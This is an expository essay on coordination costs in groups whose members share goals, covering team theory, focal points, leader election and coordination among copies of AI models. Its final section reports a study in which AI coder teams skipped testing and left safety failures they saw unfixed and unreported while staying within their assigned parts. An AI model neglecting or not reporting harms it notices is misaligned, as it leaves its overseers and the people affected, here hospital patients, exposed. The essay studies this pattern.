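# Coordination costs that remain even when all agents share goals

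## What is left to coordinate when everyone wants the same thing?

A coordination cost is the extra time and effort a group spends, and the worse decisions it makes, compared with a single mind that had all the group's information and could act everywhere at once. Incentive conflict is a separate source of loss, which arises when members want different outcomes. Members who want exactly the same thing still have to spend time finding out what the others know, settling on a plan and keeping their work consistent.

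After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, federal, state and local crews rescued more than 60,000 people in New Orleans, and presumably every crew wanted to get everyone out. Yet *Search and Rescue*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the storm, reports that agencies searched areas without knowing whether another agency had already been there. Most boat crews had no way to ask the National Guard or the Coast Guard for a helicopter. Storm damage had left the city's fire and police departments sharing one radio channel with every other first responder in the area, and officers sometimes waited 20 minutes to speak. The state wildlife department, the main source of rescue boats, sent runners to carry messages. Helicopter crews on their way to one distress call often flew over other people who needed help. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House report, states that uncoordinated search and rescue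 left residents without food and water for days.

In neighbouring Mississippi, officials split the coast into three areas, used maps and grids so that teams searched methodically, and reported good coordination. The comparison is loose, because the Mississippi crews faced debris more than standing water and the officials were judging their own operation. But a search grid doesn't change what anybody wants, so if it helps, something other than motives was wrong.

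Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, explain that an organization can fail because its members pursue different objectives. It can also fail when they share a purpose, because exchanging information, coordinating actions and making joint decisions require talking, writing, reading and thinking, which take time and energy. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, draw a similar distinction between people who fail to act together because they do not want to and those who do not know how to.

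Private information matters for both obstacles, which is one source of confusion. The term means anything one member knows and the others don't, whether or not that member wants to share it. People hide or distort such information when their aims conflict. Even when everyone shares one aim and nobody hides anything, it stays private until one member has taken the time to pass it on and another has taken the time to absorb it.

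### A two-part test

A loss is a pure coordination cost if it would remain with identical payoffs for every member, but would disappear if one unlimited mind with all the members' combined knowledge replaced the group.

A searcher might skip the last street because he is tired and nobody will check. If everyone had identical payoffs, he would weigh his tiredness against the danger to people on that street exactly as the rest of the group does, and would skip it only if the whole group would have chosen that. Shirking is therefore an incentive conflict, which the first condition rules out.

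Delay, by contrast, meets both conditions. It is the time between information reaching a group and the group acting on it. For example, a boat crew might find someone who needs an airlift and wait 20 minutes for the radio channel. Giving everyone the same payoff would not shorten the queue, and a single mind would have had no message to send.

Whether duplicated work is a coordination cost depends on why it happened. If two crews search the same street because neither knows about the other, the duplication is a coordination cost. If they do so because each agency wants credit for the rescue, the cause is incentive conflict. If a commander orders a second search in case the first crew missed someone in an attic, there may be no loss at all, because a single planner controlling both crews might well have ordered it too.

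The second condition also rules out plain scarcity, though scarcity can be hard to recognize. The New Orleans fire department owned no boats and the police department owned five. Sharing information within those two departments would not have given them more. But the federal Department of the Interior had 300 boats available, and its emergency coordinator told the Senate investigators that the list went to a White House council five days after landfall. The lead federal emergency official in Louisiana did not know about the offer. Some of the apparent boat shortage was therefore a failure to pass on information about available boats.

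The test is slightly too broad. A lone pilot who misreads a map also does worse than an unlimited mind would, and no payoff scheme would prevent the mistake, but no group is involved, so this isn't a coordination cost. For ordinary human errors like this, it is fairer to compare the group with one person of the same ability who has everyone's information.

### Where the distinction comes from

The single mind in the test goes back at least to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that if one mind had all the relevant information about wants and means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But no one mind has it all, because the knowledge is scattered among many people in often contradictory pieces, such as the knowledge of a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty journeys of tramp steamers. Prices convey some of this knowledge.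 When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize on it without ever learning why. Hayek allowed that one mind with all the information could conceivably have reached the same solution. But his individuals also have their own ends, so his problem includes both scattered knowledge and differing goals.

Herbert Simon studied the problem inside organizations. In 1947, and again with James March in 1958, he explained organizations' behavior partly by each member's limited ability to process information.

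In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Jacob Marschak (1955) proposed to begin the study of organizations with a particularly simple kind, one without conflicts of interest, which he called a team. In their 1972 book, he and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) presents this definition alongside looser ones. Bengt Holmström, for instance, used the word in 1982 for any group whose productive inputs are related, whatever its members want. In a dictionary entry on the subject, Radner (2018) gives team members common beliefs as well as common interests. The usual model is a common prior, in which all members hold the same starting probabilities before any of them observes anything.

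In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) writes that Marschak had in mind a specific gap in economists' reasoning. They justified decentralized decisions by the cost of sending information, but then looked for procedures that reached the same perfect allocation as if sending it cost nothing. Arrow pointed out that if it did cost nothing, one could send all the facts to one place and compute the answer at once. Someone would still have to do the computing, however. Van Zandt covers this problem in *Decentralized Information Processing in the Theory of Organizations*, explaining that one manager can run a firm or an economy of any size in a model without limits on processing.

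Kenneth Arrow brought these ideas together in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), a short book on the costs of acquiring information. As Garicano and Prat recount the argument, an organization is useful because it can take in more information than any individual. It can develop a specialized code to make communication easier, and it can use authority, because following one person's decision takes less communication than having everyone learn everything. On this account, a boss is useful even when nobody needs disciplining. Most economists nevertheless went on to study incentives, and Garicano and Prat describe the study of coordination under cognitive limits as less developed.

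### Telling the two apart in practice

Real organizations rarely have coordination problems without incentive problems, or the reverse. Garicano and Rayo treat the FBI's failure to foresee the September 11 attacks as an incentive problem, though it looks like a failure to pool information. A field agent had to choose between pursuing leads on individual cases and working with others on broad patterns, and organizations find individual work easier to measure and reward.

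Failures that involve conflicting interests can also be mistaken for failures that don't. Garicano and Rayo class the collapse of Spain's savings banks as a failure without any conflict of interest, where banks whose chairman had neither graduate education nor banking experience had around 40% more non-performing loans. But these chairmen were political appointees, and it seems unlikely that whoever appointed them wanted only sound loans. Garicano and Rayo also recommend that people who make appointments have well-aligned rewards, which is a remedy for incentive conflict.

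Conflicts of interest and coordination costs are hardest to tell apart in communication. A manager who favours his own division will slant his reports, and headquarters, knowing this, will discount them. An outside observer would see that the reports convey little and might well blame the reporting system rather than his bias. Garicano and Prat review models in which such bias is the only limit on what managers can tell each other.

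New technology could in principle separate the effects of coordination from those of incentives, since it makes information easier to get without directly changing anyone's aims. But it often changes incentives too. Data recorders in trucks improved coordination by helping firms match loads with vehicles, but they also let firms monitor how fast and carefully drivers drove. Emergency calls are a cleaner case. Athey and Stern (2002), whose work Garicano and Rayo summarize, found that after emergency services adopted enhanced 911 systems, which show the operator where a caller is, fewer patients died before the ambulance arrived.

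Perhaps the clearest failure in Garicano and Rayo's survey happened in 1994, when two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over a no-fly zone in Iraq. The two services used the same acronyms for different places and did not share the electronic codes that identify aircraft as friendly. The jet pilots found helicopters where they expected none, queried them, got the wrong code back and fired. All the Army personnel involved died, along with civilians. Nobody on either side wanted this, though rivalry may be part of the reason two services of one military had incompatible codes. Garicano and Rayo say they use their cases as parables and not as direct evidence of causes, which seems right.

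### Holding the goal fixed

Theorists avoid these difficulties by assuming away conflicts of interest. In *Organization Structure*, Thomas Marschak (2006) first analyzes what he calls the "incentive-free" case, in which members follow the organization's rules like selfless team members or well-programmed robots. He then considers self-interested members. Any inefficiency in the first case can't come from conflict.

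A small model from Garicano and Rayo includes both losses. Two agents each have their own task, whose value only they know and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. They can instead do a joint task, worth 1 in this example, and should do so whenever their own tasks are worth less than 1 in total. Suppose each can send the other only one word, "high" or "low", and they do the joint task when both send "low".

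If the agents share a goal, the best rule is to send "low" for any value below two-thirds. If each instead keeps the proceeds of their own task, and half the proceeds of the joint one, neither will join in when their own task is worth more than a half, so the threshold drops to a half. For a threshold *w*, the expected total is 1 + *w*² − *w*³. Working the model through gives these figures:

| Who decides | Expected total |
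|---|---|
| One mind that sees both values | 1.167 |
| Two agents with one goal, one word each | 1.148 |
| Two self-interested agents, one word each | 1.125 |
| Two self-interested agents, unlimited words | 1.125 |
| Two agents with one goal, no messages | 1.000 |

The coordination cost of having only two words is 0.019, the gap between the first two rows, and self-interest adds a further loss of 0.023. However, the size of each loss depends on whether the other limitation is present. With unlimited words, agents who share a goal do as well as the single mind, so the loss from self-interest rises to 0.042. A richer language doesn't help the self-interested pair at all, so a consultant who gave them one would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that two words are enough for any pair.

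Experimenters can't specify what their subjects want, so they pay everyone for the group's result. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) gives the theoretical case for this. A team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest, and an employer can get employees to behave like a team by paying each a fixed salary plus a share of the organization's payoff. In Groves's model, any positive share is enough. He conceded that a larger share would probably motivate people more, but he left this out of the model. The same gap exists in the laboratory, where subjects on a common payment may still get bored or care about looking clever, and the payment does nothing to align those motives. Such groups are closer to a team than most firms are, but they don't fully meet the definition.

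Software may come closer to Marschak's robots. AI copies, which are separate running instances of one model, share weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so they may also share goals. But each copy has its own context, the text and data in front of it as it runs, so two copies with identical goals can still hold private information. Before both can act on information that only one of them has, that copy has to write a message and the other has to read it. This communication is a coordination cost, although some people infer from the shared weights and goals that a large population of copies would coordinate almost without cost.

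## How much does a group lose when its members see different things?

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams gives a way to measure this loss. The *state* x is everything relevant that the members don't control, such as how many people are stranded on each street. The members share a prior over x. Each member i sees a *signal* yᵢ, which depends on the state but usually reveals only part of it, and follows a *decision rule* αᵢ, which gives an action aᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ) for every possible signal. All the members want to maximize the expected value of the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on the state and everyone's actions.

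An information structure describes which member observes what before acting. An analyst compares two structures by finding the decision rules that give the highest expected payoff under each. The difference between those payoffs is the most that the group should pay to switch. In Arrow's statement of the problem, someone chooses the rules for all the members jointly and in advance. Each member therefore knows how a colleague will respond to any observation, but may not know what the colleague has observed.

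### A two-person example

Suppose two members run one site each. The right action is x₁ at one site and x₂ at the other, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The group also does better if the two actions are close together, perhaps because the sites share equipment. Its loss is

(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

where k is the importance of avoiding a mismatch.

A single decision-maker who saw both numbers would shrink the gap between the actions from x₁ − x₂ to (x₁ − x₂)/(1 + 2k), for an expected loss of 2k/(1 + 2k). If each member sees only his own number, member 1 knows nothing about x₂, so his best guess for a₂ is its average, 0. He therefore chooses a₁ = x₁/(1 + k), which minimizes (a₁ − x₁)² + ka₁². Member 2 reasons in the same way, and the expected loss is 2k/(1 + k). If both ignore what they see and choose 0, their actions match but suit neither site,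 and the expected loss is 2.

| Expected loss | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mind sees both numbers | 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Each sees his own, and member 1 also tells member 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Each sees only his own | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Both ignore what they see | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each does exactly what suits his own site | 0 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

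At k = 1, even the single mind loses 0.67, because the sites need different things and a mismatch adds to the loss. The coordination cost is the remaining 0.33, which the members could avoid by telling each other what they see. A message in one direction removes exactly half of this cost, and a message in the other direction removes the rest.

As k grows, a member's private observation loses almost all its value unless he shares it. Unshared, it lowers the group's loss by 2/(1 + k), which is 1 at k = 1 but only 0.02 at k = 100. A member who can't warn his partner has to stay close to 0, where the partner expects him to be. The value of sharing rises from 0.33 towards 1 as k grows.

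The last row shows the result when each member treats his own site as the whole problem. When k is above 1, this group would do better if its members observed nothing.

### Can more information do harm?

In the model, better information can't harm a team. Garicano and Prat explain that a member who receives it could always keep using his old rule, so he would change the rule only if that raised the team's expected payoff. This assumes that ignoring information is free and that members choose their new rules to benefit the whole team. The members in the last row of the table don't choose their rules this way, so seeing more makes them worse off.

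More information can hurt players when each has their own payoff. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a card game devised by Bassan and colleagues. One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best by naming the opposite colour, so each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and get $2 each.

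Seeing the card hurts the players only because neither will agree to name the wrong colour. If they pooled their winnings as a team, they would always name different colours and win $6 in total, whether or not they had seen the card.

More information can harm a group that faces a rival, even when the group's members share a goal. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) contains an example in which more information raises the expected cost to each of two teams from 1/6 to 2.

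### When individual improvement is not enough

The two-person example was easy because we could work out each member's rule separately. A set of rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no member could raise the expected payoff by changing only his own rule. The best set of rules must pass this test, since any improvement one member could make alone would benefit everyone. But some sets of rules pass it without being the best.

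In Arrow's example of a production team, one unit of output takes one unit of each input, so the scarcest input limits production. Each manager sees only the supply of his own input and decides how much to commit. Whatever he holds back has a smaller value in some other use. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to commit all he has up to the same fixed amount and hold back the rest.

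Suppose there are two inputs, and the supply of each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Output is worth 1 per unit, and input held back is worth 0.25 per unit. The best ceiling is then 0.5, which gives an expected value of 0.354, compared with 0.417 if a single manager saw both supplies. However, every common ceiling from 0 to 0.75 is person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither manager can do better by changing only his own rule. With a ceiling of 0, the team produces nothing and its expected value is only 0.25. Because one input is useless without the other, the managers can improve on this only if both change at once, even though they share the same goal.

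Garicano and Prat give conditions that rule this out. The payoff must be concave and differentiable in the members' actions, which roughly means that its graph is a single hill with no sharp edges. On such a hill, if no member can raise the payoff by acting alone, the members can't raise it by acting together either. Arrow's payoff is concave, but it has a sharp ridge where the committed amounts are equal, and the members can raise the payoff by moving along the ridge, which requires them to change their amounts together. The payoff in the two-person example is smooth and has one peak, so the rule a = x/(1 + k) is the best available.

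One more condition is that no member's action may change what another member sees. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues explain in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* that a member who can change what others see may act partly to pass on information. The single hill then usually disappears, even if the payoff looks as simple as before, and the best rules can become very hard to compute.

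### Following local facts or staying predictable

Real organizations can change how much their members depend on each other's private information by redesigning jobs or paying for better communication. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) studies this choice in a model of an organization with n tasks. Each task has a main action that should fit local facts, and n − 1 supporting actions that should fit the main actions of the other tasks. A worker handles t tasks and sees the local facts for only those tasks. Workers tell each other what they have seen, and a message gets through with probability p.

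When local facts differ from what everyone expected, the best main action moves by only a fraction of the difference:

φ / [φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)]

Here φ is the importance of fitting local facts and β is the importance of fitting the other tasks. If two workers each do one task without communicating, and φ = 1 and β = k, the fraction is 1/(1 + k), as in the two-person example.

If there are twelve tasks and φ equals β, twelve specialists who can't communicate should each respond to one-twelfth of what they see. If nine messages in ten get through, they should respond to almost half. The organization could instead give up some specialization. Without communication, two workers with six tasks each should respond to one-seventh, and one worker with all twelve can respond fully.

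Most of the benefit of broader jobs therefore comes when jobs are already broad, which is why Dessein and Santos expect organizations to cluster into two types, one with narrow jobs, little communication and fixed plans, and the other with broad jobs, a lot of communication and freedom to adapt. Organizations in between tend to do worse than both, unless broad jobs become very costly. Better communication can therefore also make jobs broader. A firm that could only run on fixed plans may start letting its workers adapt, and it then needs broader jobs to keep their adaptations consistent.

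Dessein and Santos illustrate the problem with a case from Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time from one basic design. The groups made changes, many of them improvements, without telling each other, and the finished parts usually didn't fit together. Every group was making its own part better, much like the members in the last row of the table.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Firms tend to adopt information technology, broad jobs and employee autonomy together, but that could have other explanations. Dessein and Santos also make a more surprising prediction, that tightly linked tasks can lead to narrower jobs. They support it with a study of Japanese and American firms in which the relationship was significant only at the 10 percent level.

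### Should members see the same things?

In the cases so far, members see different things because they work in different places. An organization can also choose how similarly its members see the same thing, through hiring and training. In *Should a team be homogeneous?*, Prat (2002) finds that whether similarity helps depends on whether the members' actions are complements or substitutes. Actions are complements when doing more of one raises the value of doing more of another, and substitutes when it lowers that value.

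Suppose two members must each judge whether a bridge is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. They are right or wrong together if they have the same training and use the same evidence, but their errors are independent if their backgrounds are different enough.

| Chance of success | Same errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The job succeeds only if both are right | 80% | 64% |
| The job succeeds if either is right | 80% | 96% |

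When both members have to be right, it is better for their mistakes to coincide, since a second mistake does no further damage, but when one correct judgement is enough, it is better for the mistakes to happen at different times. Prat proves a general version of this in *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (1998), the working paper that preceded the article. If actions are complements, at least one of the best teams has members of only one type. If they are substitutes, at least one of the best teams is mixed, provided that the payoff is concave and no single type is better than all the others. Both results assume that it doesn't matter which member takes which action, so they don't cover teams that need different specialists, such as a doctor and a pilot.

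Prat's examples are armies, which train their officers at the same few schools, and university departments, which avoid hiring their own graduates. A battalion can fail if its soldiers interpret the same event differently, whereas researchers gain by searching in different directions. The examples fit his argument, but armies and universities have other reasons for their hiring policies, and Prat lists motivation, incentives and secrecy among the factors he leaves out.

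He also assumes that members can't talk between seeing their signals and acting. This matters a lot when both have to be right, because if they could talk, two members with independent errors could agree to follow one member's judgement and get back to 80%. Similar training therefore partly replaces communication, and helps most where communication is poor.

### Does the loss grow with the team?

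Private information does not always do more damage in a larger team, even though each member is ignorant of more people's facts. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team in which a resource manager divides resources among many production processes, and each process has a manager who makes a local decision. It compares the case where everyone knows everything with the case where the resource manager knows everything but each process manager knows only his own process. In large teams, telling the process managers about the other processes is worth approximately nothing per process.

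*Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) presents an earlier model that helps explain why. A local manager doesn't know exactly how much of the resource he will get, because that depends on what the others need. But he only has to predict their average need, and averages of many independent quantities are easy to predict. With n managers, the expected squared error of each prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The total loss across all managers therefore stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises join, and the percentage loss goes to zero.

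The same thing happens in the two-person example if each member has to stay close to the group's average action. With the penalty set to match k = 1 for two members, the total coordination cost is 0.33 for two members, 0.43 for ten and 0.44 for a hundred. But this result depends on members being linked through an average. The next table compares three kinds of link, all without communication. The bottom row uses Dessein and Santos's model with one task per worker and φ = β = 1.

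| Coordination cost per member | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has to fit the group average | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Each has to fit one particular partner | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each has to fit every other member's task | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

So group size by itself is neither good nor bad in these models. Members who draw on a common budget or stock of materials are close to the top row, so pessimism about large groups seems misplaced in their case. The designers of a camera are closer to the bottom row, because the lens has to fit the actual camera body rather than an average one.

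Arrow and Radner's result also needs the processes to be independent and alike. If one event affects many of them at once, the errors no longer average out. The resource manager still has full information about every process, which someone has to send and the manager has to absorb.

Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, extend the optimistic case to teams that act repeatedly, with interchangeable members whose situations change over time. They prove that in a large team, members who all follow one rule, based on their own situation and the current spread of situations across the group, do almost as well as members who know everything about everyone. Each member needs to know much less, but someone still has to compile the information about the group and send it out at every step.

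### The missing price of communication

These models measure the benefit of communication but not its cost. According to Arrow, team theory represents communication costs only as scarcity, by allowing a fixed amount of communication in fixed channels. Garicano and Prat consider this the theory's main weakness, because the cost and feasibility of an information structure must come from outside the model.

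They give the example of management by exception, in which workers act alone in normal times and call a meeting when one of them sees something abnormal. Suppose that, in the two-person example with k = 1, each site needs the usual action of 0 on nine days out of ten and a very different action on the tenth, with the variance still equal to 1. If the members meet whenever either site is abnormal, they meet on 19% of days. On the other days, each can infer from the absence of a call that the other's number is 0. They therefore do as well as one person who sees everything, and save 0.33 a day compared with never meeting. Meeting only on abnormal days is worthwhile if a meeting costs less than about 1.75, whereas meeting every day is worthwhile only if a meeting costs less than 0.33. The model can't be used to work out whether a meeting costs 0.1 or 10.

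## How do agents with one goal settle on who does what?

Team theory assumes that someone chooses all the members' decision rules together in advance. Without such a person, a team can fail even if all its members see the same facts, because several plans may be equally good and everyone has to follow the same one. If a phone call drops, both people want to reconnect and neither minds who dials. But if both dial, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected.

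When a phone call drops, both people want to reconnect, but one has to dial while the other waits. The philosopher David Lewis calls this a coordination problem in *Convention* (1969). Each person's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and so on. Thinking harder may not help, because "I'll wait, since she expects me to wait" is as sound as "I'll dial, since she expects me to dial". A single mind controlling both phones could pick at random which one dials.

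Lewis describes three ways to solve a coordination problem. People can agree on a plan, if communicating is practical. They can choose an option that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point in 1960. Or they can do what worked last time. A solution that people keep repeating because they expect each other to repeat it becomes a convention, such as driving on the right. Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the convention, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), later work has kept the core idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems.

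Precedents can be ambiguous, though. Suppose I called you yesterday, the line dropped, and I called back. Today you call me and it drops again. We could follow yesterday's example by having me call back, or by having the original caller call back, which would now be you.

### Finding the option that stands out

Schelling's subjects did much better than chance at new problems of this kind, but later experiments found limits. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid pairs of students $5 each if, without communicating, both chose the same one of three cards. The students shuffled their cards first, so they couldn't rely on the order.

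When the cards listed James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% of students chose Tianjin, the only city. Two randomly chosen students would have matched about 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the cards listed Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices split almost evenly and the matching rate fell to chance, even though Shanghai was just as much the odd one out. When the experimenters asked other students to look for the option that was different, 92% chose Shanghai, enough for a matching rate of about 87%.

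Most students could apply a rule that would have solved the problem once someone pointed it out. Without that help, they failed because several famous names stood out for different reasons. The gap between 33% and 87% is an example of a coordination cost, since every student wanted the same thing and had the same information. Focal points are weaker still when interests conflict even slightly. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that labels lost much of their effect when the players' payoffs differed by tiny amounts.

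### When agents have to differ

Some problems require agents to make different choices. Lewis's example is a group of campers looking for firewood, where anyone who follows another camper's route finds nothing left. He points out that whether agents are doing the same thing or different things depends partly on how their actions are described. When a phone call is cut off, one person has to dial and the other has to wait, but both can follow the same rule, "dial if you made the original call". The rule works because the original call already distinguishes the two people.

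If nothing distinguishes the agents, no deterministic rule can give them different roles. Deterministic agents always respond to the same input in the same way, so identical ones that see the same things will all make the same choice. Computer scientists call the task of getting them to differ *symmetry breaking*.

Suppose four identical processors connected in a ring have to choose exactly one of themselves as leader. They start in the same state and run the same program in step, so at every step all four send the same message, receive the same message and change in the same way. If one declares itself leader, the other three do so at the same moment. The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove by induction that this happens in a ring of any size, even if the processors know its size.

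Dana Angluin proved the classic impossibility result in 1980. Itai and Rodeh summarize her argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. It depends only on processors on opposite sides of the ring staying in matching states. Better communication would not help, because identical processors would still send each other the same messages.

Random choice avoids the problem. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each remaining candidate volunteers with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of candidates left. All the processors start as candidates, and a lone volunteer becomes leader. If there are several volunteers, only they remain candidates, and if there are none, all the candidates try again. With 100 processors, the chance of exactly one volunteer in the first round is 37%. The average number of rounds approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. However, each round lasts until a message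 has travelled around the whole ring, so 100 processors need about 244 steps on average. The processors must also know the size of the ring and keep working throughout.

Randomness is less effective at dividing up work. Suppose 100 agents each choose at random from 100 equally important tasks, and each task needs only one agent.

| How the agents choose | Tasks covered |
|---|---|
| Identical deterministic agents with identical inputs | 1 |
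| Each agent chooses independently at random | about 63 |
| Agent 1 takes task 1, agent 2 takes task 2, and so on | 100 |

If 100 agents each choose one of 100 tasks at random, each agent misses any given task with probability 0.99, so all of them miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average, about 37 tasks therefore go undone, and more would if the agents favoured some tasks over others. Reducing the expected number of undone tasks to one would take about 458 agents choosing at random.

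If the agents can see which tasks are taken, and all but one of the agents on each contested task leave it, those who leave can repeat the process. Successive rounds leave roughly 37, 13 and then 5 tasks uncovered. Numbering the agents and tasks makes these rounds unnecessary, but someone has to assign the numbers, which is one reason to choose a leader.

### Copies of one language model

Copies of an AI model are much like identical processors, although language models usually have some randomness. They draw each word, or piece of a word, according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

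In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to collect eight balls in ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. At temperature 0, the pair never finished. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, since neither name indicates which balls to take. A higher temperature led the copies to choose different balls on some steps, but it made them less successful in another version, where both had to choose the same ball.

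Asking each copy to predict the other's choice was not enough either. Predictions were more than 90% accurate when the copies had to match, but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the balls. In the method that worked best, each copy inferred from the scene whether to match or divide, worked out a division for the whole team, and took the part that went with its role name, "Leader" or "Follower". On the full benchmark, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for prediction.

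Larger models may settle on who does what without special instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on one-round games, telling each copy that the other players were running the same model. Several small models did well when both players had to match, but came close to the worst possible result when they had to differ. The two larger commercial models did much better. Results were worse in teams of two or three, but these results come only from models with at most 14 billion parameters, because testing the commercial models in teams was too expensive.

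### Partners who did not train together

Agents that learn by practising together develop conventions that a stranger won't know. Researchers call working with such a stranger *zero-shot coordination*. Sharing a goal can make an unfamiliar player harder to deal with. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), some training methods produce agents that beat humans in zero-sum games, where they can exploit an opponent's mistakes, but do less well in games with a common payoff, because their habits are too rigid.

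*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) was an early response to the problem of coordinating with a stranger. In its introductory example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They do better by pulling the tenth lever, which both can identify because it is the only one with a different reward.

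Other-play randomly relabels equivalent options during training, so that conventions built on arbitrary labels earn little reward. Agents trained this way could play the cooperative card game Hanabi with other AI systems and with humans. But the method needed a list of which options were equivalent, and Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that it can still produce several equally good but incompatible strategies. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for their formal version of the problem. They then concluded that this version was the wrong one, because its solution relied on arbitrary tie-breaking, which researchers had wanted to avoid.

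Later work has tried other ways to prepare agents for partners they haven't trained with. Training with more varied partners often falls short, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which instead varies the situations agents meet by blocking off parts of the environment. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, which amounts to teaching them to use focal points. Both methods improved results with unfamiliar partners.

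A simpler solution is to write the convention down. Human Hanabi players who have never met often agree to use a published set of conventions, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes AI agents that turn written conventions directly into working strategies. For agents that can read, most of the remaining difficulty is in situations without a written convention. Some layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, for instance, require partners to establish a convention as they play.

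### Work that belongs to nobody

A division of labour can also fail because a task is missing from it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave a job either to one AI agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both.

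The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the problems they found. Differences in testing, finding problems and fixing them statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The experimenters did not control these behaviours directly, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

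Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

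The evidence is weaker for a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone added less than 2 points there, and differences in checking explained little of the gap. Some of the sepsis gap may also not be a loss, since programs that treat fewer patients cost less. But a team seems to have little reason to choose to treat fewer patients without testing its program.

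Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility. The term covers both unclear roles, where nobody knows whose job something is, and free-riding, where people leave a job to others to save effort. Only free-riding is an incentive conflict.

Suppose any of eight coders can run a check at a cost of 1 unit, one check is enough, and the team loses 100 units if nobody runs it. If the coders share a goal but can't communicate and have nothing to distinguish them, their best strategy is for each to run the check with probability 0.48. If each coder instead considers only the cost of their own check and an eighth of the loss, each runs it with probability 0.30 in equilibrium.

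| | Chance that nobody checks | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One named coder checks | 0% | 1.0 |
| Shared goal, nobody named | 0.5% | 4.4 |
| Self-interested coders, nobody named | 5.6% | 8.0 |

Unclear roles cause a loss of 3.4 here, mostly from duplicated checks, and free-riding adds another 3.6. Naming one coder to do the check solves both problems, because even a selfish coder would rather lose 1 by checking than bear an eighth of the loss if nobody checks. So we can't tell from the safety lead's success whether the AI teams had unclear roles or free-riding.

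Other details suggest that roles were unclear. The agents had no separate rewards, but they tended to stay within their assigned parts even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this can be sensible, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that oversteps its assignment can also cause harm. Still, a coder that cared only about the team's result would at least have reported a failure it saw, so some of these agents seem to have treated the assignment itself as the goal.

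## Why is it harder to compute a plan for several agents than for one?

A group doesn't have to settle on a plan together if one planner writes everyone's instructions in advance. But finding the best instructions can be far harder for two agents than for one, even if the planner knows exactly how the world works and both agents do whatever they are told.

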